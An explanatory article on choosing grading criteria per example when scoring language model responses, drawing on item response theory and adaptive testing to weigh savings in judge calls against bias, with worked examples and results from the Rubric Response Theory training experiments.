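# Choosing grading criteria for each example: what adaptive testing theory says about efficiency and bias

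## Grading by criteria, and tests that choose their questions

Rubric grading means judging work against a written list of criteria instead of by overall impression. Teachers have long graded essays this way, and researchers now grade the output of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) the same way. A person or another model checks a response against each criterion, and a formula turns the results into a score. Many evaluation systems score different responses on different criteria, either because no fixed list fits every case or because checking the full list costs too much.

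Educational testers faced this problem decades ago. A computerized adaptive test chooses each examinee's questions during the test, so two examinees may share few questions and still receive scores on the same scale. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of testing, have worked out when this practice distorts the scores. Much, but not all, of their theory applies to choosing grading criteria.

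### A graded answer

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a judge can check separately. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), includes a typical rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. A language model wrote the criteria from this answer.

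Suppose a response works through the formula, reaches 780 mEq, warns against overcorrection and proposes giving half, 390 mEq. It uses the patient's weight but leaves out his blood values, and it passes over what the base deficit indicates. A judge, human or model, would probably return these verdicts:

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | Essential | 5 | Met | 5 |
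| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | Not met | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 | Not met | 0 |

The response earns 12 of 22 points, a score of 0.55. This is the full-rubric score: the weighted share of criteria met when the judge checks every one. (The original rubric has a seventh criterion, a penalty of one point that does not apply to this response.)

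Scoring conventions vary. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on hospital decision support, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of points for the criteria present in the response, divided by the sum of all positive points and cut off at 0 and 1. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) allows half credit and deducts half a criterion's value for an error; a response that met one of seven criteria and partly met three others scored 35.71 out of 100. *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses no weights and acknowledges that equal weighting cannot reflect how severe different clinical errors are.

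A second response to the bicarbonate question might apply the formula, recommend 150 mEq and note the severe acidosis, with no further explanation. It would earn 12 points, the same as the first response, which recommended more than twice the reference dose. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to weighted sums because quite different patterns of verdicts can produce the same number. Changing the weights changes the scores but doesn't necessarily help. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with a fixed value per category (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional). With those values, the response with the wrong dose would score 0.55 on these six criteria and the one with the right dose would score 0.52.

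Checking criteria one at a time also costs money. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework that calls the judge model separately for each criterion, so that judging one criterion does not influence the verdict on the next. Grading three AI research assistants on 65 questions, with 931 criteria in all and two judges, required 5,586 verdicts.

### Why criteria differ from one prompt to the next

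None of the bicarbonate criteria would help grade advice to a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' rubric for that query has 14 criteria. One awards 10 points for saying that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise, and another deducts 10 for advising someone to pull strongly on the baby's head. A generic list (accurate, complete, clear) would fit both queries but include little that is specific to either.

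*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), which reproduces the labour rubric, measured how much such specificity helps. It took queries from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and had judge models of several sizes score a good and a bad response to each. The judges used either no rubric, 5 general criteria, 37 criteria shared across many queries, or the criteria physicians had written for that query. They preferred the good response most reliably with the query-specific criteria. With coarser criteria, they often marked both responses as satisfactory, which left many ties.

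The test favored query-specific criteria, though. To get bad responses, Dhole and Agichtein had a model write answers that followed rubrics for other, randomly chosen queries. Those answers miss the point of the query, which is exactly what query-specific criteria catch. Two competent answers that differ in one detail would be harder to tell apart. Gunjal and colleagues offer some independent support for specific criteria. They found that a model trained on a fixed generic list did worse than models trained on prompt-specific rubrics, though the generic list also weighted all its criteria equally, which may explain part of the difference.

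When each prompt has its own criteria, the number of criteria can also vary. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, gives more criteria to questions that need a detailed clinical evaluation. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote rubrics with 1 to 15 criteria each.

### How an adaptive test runs

Thompson and Weiss (2011), in *A Framework for the Development of Computerized Adaptive Tests*, divide an adaptive test into five parts: a calibrated pool of questions, a starting point, a rule for selecting the next question, a scoring method and a stopping rule.

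Before anyone takes the real test, the testing organisation calibrates each question, or item, by giving it to a large sample of people and estimating its statistical properties from their answers. The two most important properties are difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Thompson and Weiss cite a recommendation of 500 to 1,000 examinees per item for one common model. Item response theory, the statistical framework behind most adaptive tests, uses these estimates to put items and examinees on the same scale, so a program can match items to each examinee.

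The program usually starts with an estimate of average ability, which is zero on the scale, because it has no information about the candidate. It then repeatedly presents a question, scores the answer, updates the estimate and chooses the next question. NCSBN (2022), the council of US nursing boards, illustrates the process for its licensing exam, the NCLEX. After one correct answer, the estimate might be around 0.5, with a very wide band of uncertainty. The program then chooses a question of about that difficulty. Another correct answer raises the estimate and narrows the band a little.

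The usual selection rule picks the item with the most information at the current ability estimate, which is roughly the item whose answer should narrow that estimate most. Items that an examinee is almost sure to get right, or wrong, add almost no information. A well-built adaptive test therefore leaves nearly every examinee with about half the answers correct, whatever their ability (Weiss and Şahin, 2024, *Computerized Adaptive Testing*). In practice, testing organisations also restrict the rule, and may require a certain share of algebra in a mathematics test or limit how often the most discriminating items appear.

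Adaptive tests commonly stop once the estimate reaches a target precision. A standard error of 0.25, for instance, gives a 95% interval about one unit wide. A test that only decides pass or fail can stop sooner for most people. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* page, the nursing exam ends once there is 95% certainty that a candidate is above or below the passing standard. For candidates too close to the standard to reach that certainty, the exam runs to its maximum length and the final estimate determines the result.

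An adaptive test uses that estimate as the score. It cannot use the share of correct answers, because almost everyone gets about half right. Strong candidates differ from weak ones in the difficulty of the items they receive. Most rubric systems report the weighted share of criteria met, which does not account for difficulty.

According to Weiss and Şahin, adaptive testing usually cuts test length by 50% or more with no loss of precision. In their most striking example, an adaptive version of a 616-item psychiatric questionnaire used 30 items on average. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with scores from the full set, and the average sitting fell from 115 minutes to 22.

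### Items and criteria

The two settings line up as follows.

| Adaptive test | Rubric grading |
|---|---|
| Item (question) | Criterion |
| Examinee | Response |
| Answer, right or wrong | Verdict, met or not met |
| Ability | Latent quality |
| Item pool | Criterion pool |

Latent quality is a response's unobserved quality, which the verdicts are supposed to indicate. A criterion's difficulty is the latent quality at which responses meet it half the time, and its discrimination is how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with latent quality. Yazdani and colleagues adopt this scheme directly.

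Criteria are easier to work with than test questions in one respect. No examinee can answer an entire pool of questions. Thompson and Weiss describe a pretest in which each person would see 150 of 540 items, so anyone simulating an adaptive test on the data would have to invent the other 390 answers for each person. But a response being graded is already written, so an evaluator can check every criterion on a sample of responses and measure how much using only the selected criteria would have changed the score.

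The correspondence is weaker elsewhere, beginning with the judge. A multiple-choice answer either matches the key or doesn't, but a verdict depends on how a judge reads both the response and the criterion. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark on summarising clinical evidence, tested its judge with empty answers. For 14 of 30 items, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal and applied the penalty for refusing. Rewording the criterion fixed this. Disagreement between judges is harder to fix. In Rao and Callison-Burch's evaluation of research assistants, the two judge models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, or a moderate 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The same system averaged 0.62 under one judge and 0.77 under the other. Yet when Yazdani and colleagues collected three independent verdicts on each criterion, only 1.27% differed from the consensus. The studies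 used different judges and data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that judges differ more in their consistent habits than in random errors. Calibration would include those habits in each criterion's estimated difficulty, so changing the judge would mean calibrating again.

Rubrics are also much shorter than the item pools of adaptive tests. Wise and Kingsbury (2000) reported that many adaptive tests had pools of more than 1,000 items. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 criteria, the research-assistant questions average 14.3, and *ClinConsensus* has 30 per case. Skipping half of seven criteria saves three or four verdicts, and the skipped criteria may have no substitute. One algebra question can usually replace another, but no other criterion in the bicarbonate rubric can replace the one about the dose.

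When a pool of criteria is written for a single prompt, there is no sample of 500 earlier responses to calibrate it on. Yazdani and colleagues, who work with eight responses per prompt during training, use a small network to predict difficulty and discrimination from the wording of the prompt and criterion. Its predicted difficulties correlate with observed ones at 0.38 to 0.48, which is useful but far from what a testing organisation would accept as calibration. Prompt-specific pools also provide no common scale for comparing scores across prompts. *ClinConsensus* mixes criteria written for one case with criteria shared by many cases, and shared criteria can act as anchors that put separate scores on one scale.

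### What the choice of criteria depends on

In per-example selection, a person or program chooses which criteria from a pool to use for each prompt, response or pair of responses. The methods differ most in what information this selector is given.

In prompt-based selection, the selector uses the task but not the response. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It defined 12 skills, including logical correctness, factuality, conciseness and harmlessness, and used GPT-4 to pick the three most essential for each of 1,740 instructions. GPT-4 received the instruction, a reference answer and descriptions of the skills. Human labelers accepted about 95% of its choices on a subset of 200 instructions. Evaluators then scored each response from 1 to 5 on the chosen skills only. These skills are broader than the yes-or-no criteria of most current rubrics, but the logic of selection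 is the same. Every model that answers a given instruction is scored on the same three skills, which keeps the comparison even. However, the scores miss problems that the selector didn't anticipate. If harmlessness is not among the three skills for a chemistry problem, a response that solves the problem but adds something dangerous loses no points for it.

Verdict-based selection applies adaptive testing to grading by using the verdicts already given to choose which criterion to check next. Yazdani and colleagues do this for a whole group of responses to one prompt. After each criterion, their method re-estimates the latent quality of every response, then picks the unchecked criterion that gives the most total information across the group.

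Comparison-based selection favours criteria that bring out the differences between responses. Some methods do this by adjusting weights. Yazdani and colleagues describe two such methods from 2026. POW3R rescales human-assigned weights according to how much contrast a criterion shows across responses, and DIVA weights criteria by the variance of their scores. Both still require a verdict on every criterion, although a criterion whose weight falls close to zero is effectively dropped from the rubric.

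Criterion selection differs from two related activities. Some researchers use adaptive testing to evaluate language models, choosing the benchmark questions that will reveal a model's ability fastest. In that work the model is the examinee and each item is a whole prompt, whereas criterion selection keeps the prompt and response fixed and varies only the checks. Other researchers have models write new criteria, as Dhole and Agichtein do in the main part of *RubricRAG*. At the stricter of their two similarity thresholds, their generator missed 56% of the physicians' criteria when it was given only the query, and 41% when it was also given rubrics for similar queries. A selector avoids this kind of error because it only chooses from an existing pool of criteria, but it can't fill gaps in that pool.

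### What the scores are used for

Some rubric scores go straight into a benchmark table, while others are used to train models. If one of two responses to a prompt scores higher, the pair yields a preference label that marks that response as the preferred one. Human raters also produce such labels. Developers train a reward model on large numbers of them to predict which response a judge would favour, then use its predictions to train the policy, the language model whose behaviour they want to improve.

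A rubric score can also serve as the reward directly. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, a judge model scored them against the rubric, and the training algorithm made the better-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely. Their best variant beat training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench. In that variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so there were no individual verdicts to skip. Judging each criterion separately takes many verdicts. In Yazdani and colleagues' setup, a training step has 32 prompts with eight responses each, so it takes 1,920 verdicts if rubrics average 7.5 criteria.

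There is therefore real pressure to check fewer criteria, but doing so is risky. Dropping the dose criterion from the bicarbonate rubric raises the first response's score from 0.55 to 0.71 (12 out of 17), even though the response still recommends 390 mEq. Dropping the formula criterion instead lowers the score to 0.41. Either choice saves one verdict in six. Any scheme for selecting criteria should therefore be tested for whether it actually saves judgments and whether the score still means the same thing.

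## How much one verdict tells about quality

An evaluator learns little from a criterion that a response is almost sure to meet, just as with a test question that an examinee is almost sure to get right. Item response theory models how the chance of meeting a criterion depends on a response's latent quality, and uses that model to calculate how much an evaluator should expect to learn from a verdict.

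### The two-parameter logistic model

The model describes each criterion by its difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a. A response of latent quality q meets the criterion with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b)))

When q equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half, which matches the definition of difficulty. As q increases, P rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at b, where its slope is a/4. A response one unit above the difficulty meets the criterion 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% of the time if a is 3.

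In *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, van der Linden traces the idea to Frederic Lord in 1952, though Lord used a curve based on the normal distribution. Allan Birnbaum introduced the logistic family in 1968, in *Some Latent Trait Models and Their Use in Inferring an Examinee's Ability*. His general version has a third parameter for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If every criterion has the same discrimination, conventionally 1, the two-parameter model reduces to the Rasch model, in which criteria differ only in difficulty.

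With the logistic curve, when all responses are graded on the same criteria, their ranking depends only on the summed discriminations of the criteria they meet, not on the difficulty of those criteria. A response that meets a hard criterion and misses an easy one therefore ties with a response that does the reverse, provided the two criteria discriminate equally. (Difficulty does matter when responses are graded on different criteria.) Yazdani and colleagues use the normal curve partly to avoid such ties. With all discriminations set to 1, the normal curve separated 83% of the medical responses that tied on number of criteria met, while the logistic curve separated none.

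Otherwise the choice of model seems to matter little. Yazdani and colleagues compared versions by how often the fitted model gave a higher probability to a verdict of "met" than to one of "not met". The rate was 86.4% with difficulty alone and 87.1% with discrimination added. Adding third and fourth parameters did not raise it further.

### Fisher information

Let Y be 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The log-likelihood of q given that verdict is Y log P + (1 − Y) log(1 − P). Under the logistic model its slope with respect to q simplifies to

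a(Y − P)

This is the gap between the actual verdict and its predicted probability, multiplied by the discrimination. A positive slope moves the estimate of quality up and a negative one moves it down. At the true quality the slope averages zero, because Y averages P. Fisher information is the average of its square, and since Y − P has variance P(1 − P), that comes to

I(q) = a²P(1 − P)

*Some New Item Selection Criteria for Adaptive Testing* (Veerkamp and Berger, 1994) gives a formula for the information in one verdict that works for any response curve. It divides the squared slope of the curve by P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a pass. The squared slope reflects how fast that chance changes with quality, and P(1 − P) reflects how noisy the verdict is. Substituting the logistic slope, aP(1 − P), gives the same result, a²P(1 − P).

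The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so information peaks at q = b, where it equals a²/4. It drops to half its peak at a distance of 1.76/a on either side. Doubling the discrimination therefore quadruples the peak but halves the width of the range over which the criterion is useful.

Lord's *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems* (1980) sets out the property that makes information so convenient for test design: under the model, each item contributes independently and the contributions add up. The standard error of the estimated quality is then one over the square root of the total:

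SE = 1 / √(ΣI)

Halving the standard error requires four times as much information. A standard error of 0.25, a typical target for an adaptive test, requires total information of 16. A criterion with a discrimination of 1 provides at most 0.25 units of information, so reaching that target would take at least 64 such criteria, even if all were perfectly matched to the response. Rubrics with seven or eight criteria fall far short of the target unless their criteria discriminate much more sharply.

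### Five relevance criteria

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) estimates both parameters for five criteria. A language model used these criteria to judge documents against search queries from the NanoBEIR benchmarks. The last two columns below show the formula's results at two levels of quality.

| Criterion | a | b | Information at q = 0 | Information at q = −2.5 |
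|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | 1.17 | −2.57 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Useful information | 1.05 | −2.00 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Entity or detail match | 0.94 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Direct answer | 1.16 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Thorough treatment | 0.69 | 4.12 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.70 | 0.72 |

A document of quality 0 is on topic 95% of the time, so confirming this adds little information. It is thorough only about 6% of the time, so that verdict is also predictable, and the criterion's low discrimination makes it even less informative. The direct answer and entity match criteria together provide 72% of the information. Judging only those two reduces the calls from five to two and raises the standard error from 1.20 to 1.41.

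At −2.5 the order changes, with topical relevance and useful information accounting for 83% of the total and the share of direct answer falling from 41% to 4%. An evaluator who kept the two criteria that worked best at 0 would have a standard error of 2.94 for these poorer documents, compared with 1.29 using the two that work best for them. A fixed short list can therefore work well for some responses and be close to useless for others, which is the basic argument for choosing criteria for each example.

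### Selecting, judging and updating

An adaptive procedure needs a prior belief about the document's quality, q, before any verdict. Suppose this prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Without a prior, a single "met" would send the estimate to infinity because, as Veerkamp and Berger point out, the likelihood alone has no finite maximum while all the verdicts so far agree.

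After each verdict, the new estimate is the most probable quality given the prior and all the verdicts so far. It is the value of q at which the two influences balance:

q/4 = Σ a(Y − P)

The 4 is the prior's variance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, derives the Rasch version of this rule, in which the verdicts contribute just the sum of observed minus predicted results.

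At the starting estimate of 0, direct answer has the most information, so the judge checks it first. If the document does not directly answer the query, the estimate falls to −0.73, where the chance of a direct answer is 0.158 and both sides of the equation equal −0.18. The standard deviation shrinks from 2 to about 1.53. If the document had answered directly, the estimate would have risen to 1.42, nearly twice as far, because that verdict was less likely, with only about a 30% chance at quality 0.

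At an estimate of −0.73, entity match provides the most information (0.21), followed by useful information (0.18), topical relevance (0.13) and thorough treatment (0.02), so the judge checks entity match next. If the document fails that too, the estimate drops to −1.36 with a standard deviation of 1.38, and useful information becomes the best remaining choice at 0.25. If the document passes, the estimate returns to 0.08 with a standard deviation of 1.15. No remaining criterion would then add more than 0.10, and the evaluator might reasonably stop.

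The prior matters a lot when the process is this short. In the collection that Schmidt and colleagues used, 79% of the documents lie below −2.57, because most documents a search engine retrieves are barely relevant. A prior centred on 0 suits only the better documents. With a prior centred on −4, topical relevance would be the first criterion to check.

### What the calculation assumes

The formulas depend on four assumptions, and rubrics can break each of them.

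The model first assumes that quality has one dimension, so each response gets a single q that is supposed to explain all its verdicts. For the bicarbonate question, responses with better explanations should then also tend to recommend better doses. If the two vary separately, q is a blend of both that depends on which criteria the judge checks. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several quality scales.

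Pass rates must also rise with quality. A criterion such as "keeps the answer under 100 words" may not meet this requirement if the best answers to a hard question are long. The information formula does not reveal the problem because it squares the discrimination, *a*, so a criterion with a = −1 appears exactly as informative as one with a = 1. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for assembling compact sets of criteria, therefore discards any criterion whose fitted pass rate falls as ability rises.

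Local independence means that once quality is fixed, the verdict on one criterion does not help to predict the verdict on another. This assumption lets us add up the information from different criteria, and near-duplicate criteria violate it. Suppose a rubric contains both "directly answers the query's primary question" and "gives an explicit answer to the main question", both with the parameters of the direct answer criterion, and the two always receive the same verdict. At quality 0, the formula gives the pair an information of 0.57 and a standard error of 1.32. But the second verdict adds no information, so the true figures are those for one criterion, 0.29 and 1.87, and the reported standard error is 29% too small.

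Duplicate criteria also distort the selection. In the example above, a document that gives a direct answer has an estimated quality of 1.42 after one verdict. At that level, the duplicate has information 0.29 and the next-best criterion has 0.13. The procedure would therefore request the same verdict again and raise its estimate to 1.89 without new evidence. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures*, an article on language testing, adds that dependence between items acts as an extra dimension, so the scores partly measure whatever the related items share.

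Real rubrics seem to contain a moderate amount of such dependence. Yazdani and colleagues found that quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the association between pairs of verdicts on the same response. The rest was concentrated in pairs of criteria with similar wording, so a simple precaution that may help is to compare the texts and merge or group near-duplicates before selecting criteria. The five relevance criteria showed fairly little of it. Once Schmidt and colleagues accounted for quality, the average correlation between two criteria fell from 0.60 to 0.12.

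The fourth assumption is that the evaluator knows each criterion's difficulty and discrimination. In practice these are estimates, which can be poor for criteria written for a single prompt. Suppose the true difficulty of the "direct answer" criterion were 2.71 instead of 0.71. Its information at quality 0 would be 0.05, so the procedure's first choice would be the fourth-best of the five criteria. Errors in discrimination do more systematic harm, because choosing the criterion with the highest information favours those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. When there are few systems to calibrate on, a criterion that splits them perfectly by chance can receive a very large discrimination estimate. Chen, Sun and colleagues use a prior that pulls discriminations towards 1, so that such criteria do not dominate the selection.

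Even with known parameters, the standard error formula holds only for large numbers of verdicts. Veerkamp and Berger caution that in small samples, one divided by the information is a lower bound on the variance of the estimate. Standard errors based on two or three criteria are therefore best treated as rough guides for comparing selections.

### Information, importance and relevance

It is tempting to read "most informative" as "most worth checking", but information is a narrower idea. Three properties of a criterion need separate names:

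- **Information** is how much its verdict is expected to narrow the estimate of quality. It depends on the response's current estimate and changes as verdicts come in.
- **Importance** is how much the criterion should count, usually expressed in points. People set it according to what they value or what harm a failure would do.
- **Relevance** is whether the criterion applies to the prompt at all.

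The dose criterion in the bicarbonate rubric carries five points, the maximum. If a weak model almost always recommends the full 780 mEq, the verdict on that criterion is predictable and gives little information about which of the model's responses is better, though the criterion is just as important. The optional note about severe acidosis is worth two points, but its verdict could be far more informative if about half of the responses include the note. Similarly, when a safety failure is rare, the criterion that checks for it can matter most even though almost every response meets it.

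A criterion must be relevant before either of these matters. The rule against telling someone to pull on the baby's head is worth ten points in the labour rubric, but it is irrelevant to a question about bicarbonate. Every response there would pass it, so it would provide almost no information. Some irrelevant criteria are harder to spot. A judge asked whether a short factual answer "considers several perspectives" might say yes more often for long answers than for short ones. If the longer answers in that sample also happen to be better, the fitted discrimination will be positive and the criterion will look informative. Verdict statistics therefore can't show whether a criterion belongs in the rubric.

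Yazdani and colleagues prove that, under the logistic model, a points total measures small differences in quality with the least noise when each criterion's points are proportional to its discrimination. Points that reflect clinical severity will usually depart from these proportions and lose some precision, which is reasonable if the score is meant to reflect severity.

*CalibratedRubric* instead weights each selected criterion by its average information over the systems under evaluation. This should separate those systems more efficiently, but a serious requirement counts for little if nearly all of them satisfy it, and its weight can change when a different group of systems is evaluated. It is safer to use information only to choose which verdicts to collect, and to let whoever is responsible for what the score should mean decide how important each criterion is.

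### The first few verdicts

Fisher information measures how well a verdict separates one level of quality from others very close to it. The usual rule chooses the criterion with the most Fisher information at the current estimate, but after one or two verdicts that estimate may be far from the true quality. Chang and Ying (1996), in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, argue that the rule is a poor guide at this stage.

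If two criteria have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 3 and 1, they provide information of 2.25 and 0.25 at an estimated quality of 0, so the first looks nine times as informative. But if the response's true quality is 2, the first provides 0.02 and the second 0.10. The response was almost certain to pass the first criterion, and passing shows only that its quality is somewhere above 0. Chang and Ying conclude that an item with low discrimination can be the better choice while little is known about the examinee. This reverses the usual advice to start with the most discriminating items.

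Their alternative uses Kullback–Leibler information, which measures how well a verdict distinguishes the true quality from any other value, near or far. Since the true quality is unknown, they use the current estimate instead and average the information over an interval around it. The interval narrows in proportion to one over the square root of the number of verdicts, and the rule gradually comes to agree with the ordinary one.

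Bayesian rules deal with the same uncertainty by averaging over it. Veerkamp and Berger weight the information at every possible quality by how likely that quality is, given the verdicts so far. In their simulations this was a good alternative to the standard rule, and so was the simpler change of evaluating the standard rule at a Bayesian average of the possible qualities. Van der Linden (1996), in *Bayesian item selection criteria for adaptive testing*, tested several rules that use the full distribution of possible qualities. The rule recommended for short tests takes into account how each possible answer would change that distribution and how much information would be expected then.

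Averaging changes how the five relevance criteria compare. At the start, direct answer is 4.6 times as informative as topical relevance at the point estimate of 0, but only 1.6 times as informative when averaged over the normal prior. It ranks first either way. After the document fails that criterion, the two approaches choose different criteria. The ordinary rule, applied at −0.73, chooses entity match. Averaged over the updated distribution, useful information scores 0.163, topical relevance 0.159 and entity match 0.151, so a Bayesian rule would check useful information instead. The updated distribution has a long lower tail, and the easier criteria provide more information about whether the document belongs there.

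Those three values are so close that a wrong choice would make little difference, and the gains in simulations were also modest. With 254 reading items and 40-question tests, Chang and Ying's rule clearly reduced error at one of four ability levels. At the other three, it helped noticeably only early on, and the two rules performed about equally after 30 questions. Chen, Ankenmann and Chang (2000), in *A Comparison of Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found that four such alternatives did marginally better than the ordinary rule early in the test, but only for examinees of very low ability. They found no advantage for any rule beyond 10 items.

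The early stage is a small part of an adaptive test, but a rubric of seven criteria never gets past it. Averaging over the uncertainty takes almost no compute compared with a call to a judge model, so an evaluator has little reason to rely on the point estimate. However, a better selection rule can't make up for having only a few verdicts, and the prior still strongly influences the estimate after three or four.

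## What information-based selection saves in practice

Training a model on rubric scores requires many verdicts, so it is a natural place to try selecting criteria. Yazdani and colleagues trained on medical rubrics with about 30 criteria each, more than four times as many as the bicarbonate rubric has. Checking every criterion took nearly 7,700 calls to the judge model per training step and 62% of the step's running time. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), reduces the number of calls by using Fisher information to choose criteria.

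### Predicting difficulty from the wording

The difficulty and discrimination of criteria written for a single prompt are hard to measure during training, because two passes through the training prompts, with eight responses to each prompt per pass, produce only 16 responses per prompt.

RRT therefore predicts both parameters from the text. A pretrained embedding model converts the prompt and the criterion into vectors, and two small networks use those vectors to predict difficulty and discrimination. Yazdani and colleagues fitted the networks to verdicts they had already collected, choosing the parameters that made those verdicts most probable. Fitting took between 0.9 and 7.6 hours on one GPU, not counting the work of collecting the verdicts. The networks can keep learning as the policy changes, but the researchers kept them fixed in the selection experiments.

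During training, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and RRT starts each with an estimated quality of 0. The judge checks all eight responses against the criterion with the most total information, and RRT updates the eight estimates. These two steps repeat until the budget runs out.

Adding up information over a group of documents favours criteria that are reasonably useful for most of them. Suppose four of eight documents have quality 0 and the other four have quality −2.5, and the judge uses the five relevance criteria from the previous section. The group totals are 1.61 for topical relevance, 1.46 for useful information, 1.26 for direct answer, 1.21 for entity match and 0.12 for thorough treatment. Topical relevance has the highest total, although it ranks fourth for the better documents. The top four criteria are also much closer together than they are for a single document,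 with the first total only 1.34 times the fourth.

The reward for each response is its posterior mode, the most probable quality given its verdicts and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward doesn't use the points the rubric's author assigned. If two criteria discriminate equally, meeting the harder one raises the reward more, and missing the easier one lowers it more. Meeting one more criterion always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

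### Savings at a fixed level of accuracy

To compare selection rules, Yazdani and colleagues collected verdicts on every criterion. For each rule, they then found the smallest share of criteria that produced advantages with an average correlation of 95% with those from judging every criterion. They used four datasets: one of medical prompts and one of science prompts, both with automatically generated rubrics; a second science set from Gunjal and colleagues; and RubricBench, which has human-annotated rubrics. The table gives the average share of criteria left unjudged, separately for responses from trained models and from the base models they started from.

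| Selection rule | Trained models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Highest discrimination | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Static information | 19.3% | 19.6% |
| Adaptive information | 21.0% | 18.5% |

The static rule provides most of the benefit, even though it calculates each criterion's information only once, at quality 0, and doesn't use the verdicts. On the trained models' responses, static selection skips 9.3 percentage points more than random selection, and adapting after each criterion adds only 1.7. On the base models' responses, adapting makes the result 1.1 points worse.

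That reversal comes entirely from RubricBench, where adaptive selection skipped 14.7% of criteria and static selection skipped 19.9%. On the other three datasets, adaptive selection did as well or slightly better. Yazdani and colleagues argue that the shift between base and trained models supports adapting judge allocation as the policy changes. But RubricBench is the smallest dataset, with 150 test prompts, so one reversal there is weak evidence for or against that claim.

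Selecting by discrimination alone gave inconsistent results. On the medical rubrics it saved as much as static information (20.0%), but on RubricBench and the second science set it did no better than random selection. Difficulty probably helps because many criteria are uninformative about a given group. Between 52% and 80% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, received the same verdict for all eight responses. A selector that can predict which criteria are very easy or very hard can avoid many of these before the judge sees any responses.

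Another of their experiments may explain why updating adds so little. They hid one verdict at a time, predicted it, and measured how often a criterion that was met received a higher predicted probability than one that was not. Predictions from the text alone ranked the two correctly 74.1% of the time. Adding the response's other verdicts raised this to 79.5%, or 79.4% if all criteria had the same discrimination. But much of this accuracy comes from separating easy criteria from hard ones. For a single criterion, the other verdicts identified which responses would meet it only 65.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If earlier verdicts help only a little in predicting the next one, re-estimating quality after each verdict will seldom change the choice of criterion by much.

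### Training on half the criteria

The training experiments used a larger cut. Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with either the usual points total or RRT's estimated quality as the reward. The scores below are full-rubric scores on held-out test prompts, averaged over the four datasets.

| Reward | Criteria judged in training | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Points total | All | 73.8 |
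| Points total | Random half | 71.4 |
| Estimated quality | All | 75.2 |
| Estimated quality | 95%, adaptive | 75.1 |
| Estimated quality | 80%, adaptive | 74.9 |
| Estimated quality | Half, adaptive | 73.9 |
| Estimated quality | Random half | 73.2 |

With an adaptively chosen half of the criteria, RRT came within 0.1 points of standard training with all the criteria. The same was true of the unweighted share of criteria met. Selection accounts for only part of this result. With a random half of the criteria, switching from the points total to estimated quality raised the score by 1.8 points. Choosing the half adaptively added 0.7. RRT still scored lower than it did with all the criteria, by 2.0 points with a random half and 1.3 with an adaptively chosen half, so adaptive selection recovered about a third of the loss.

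RRT matched standard training with half the verdicts because its 1.4-point lead with full judging offset the loss from using fewer. RRT may not have that lead on other base models. On Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of criteria met under RRT with full judging was within 0.2 points of standard training. Yazdani and colleagues did not test the half budget on those models, but a similar loss would put RRT below standard training.

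They ran each training condition only once. Their confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs, so a gap of 0.7 points could be partly luck. They also did no training run with static selection, so the experiments can't show whether updating after each verdict worked better during training than a list fixed in advance.

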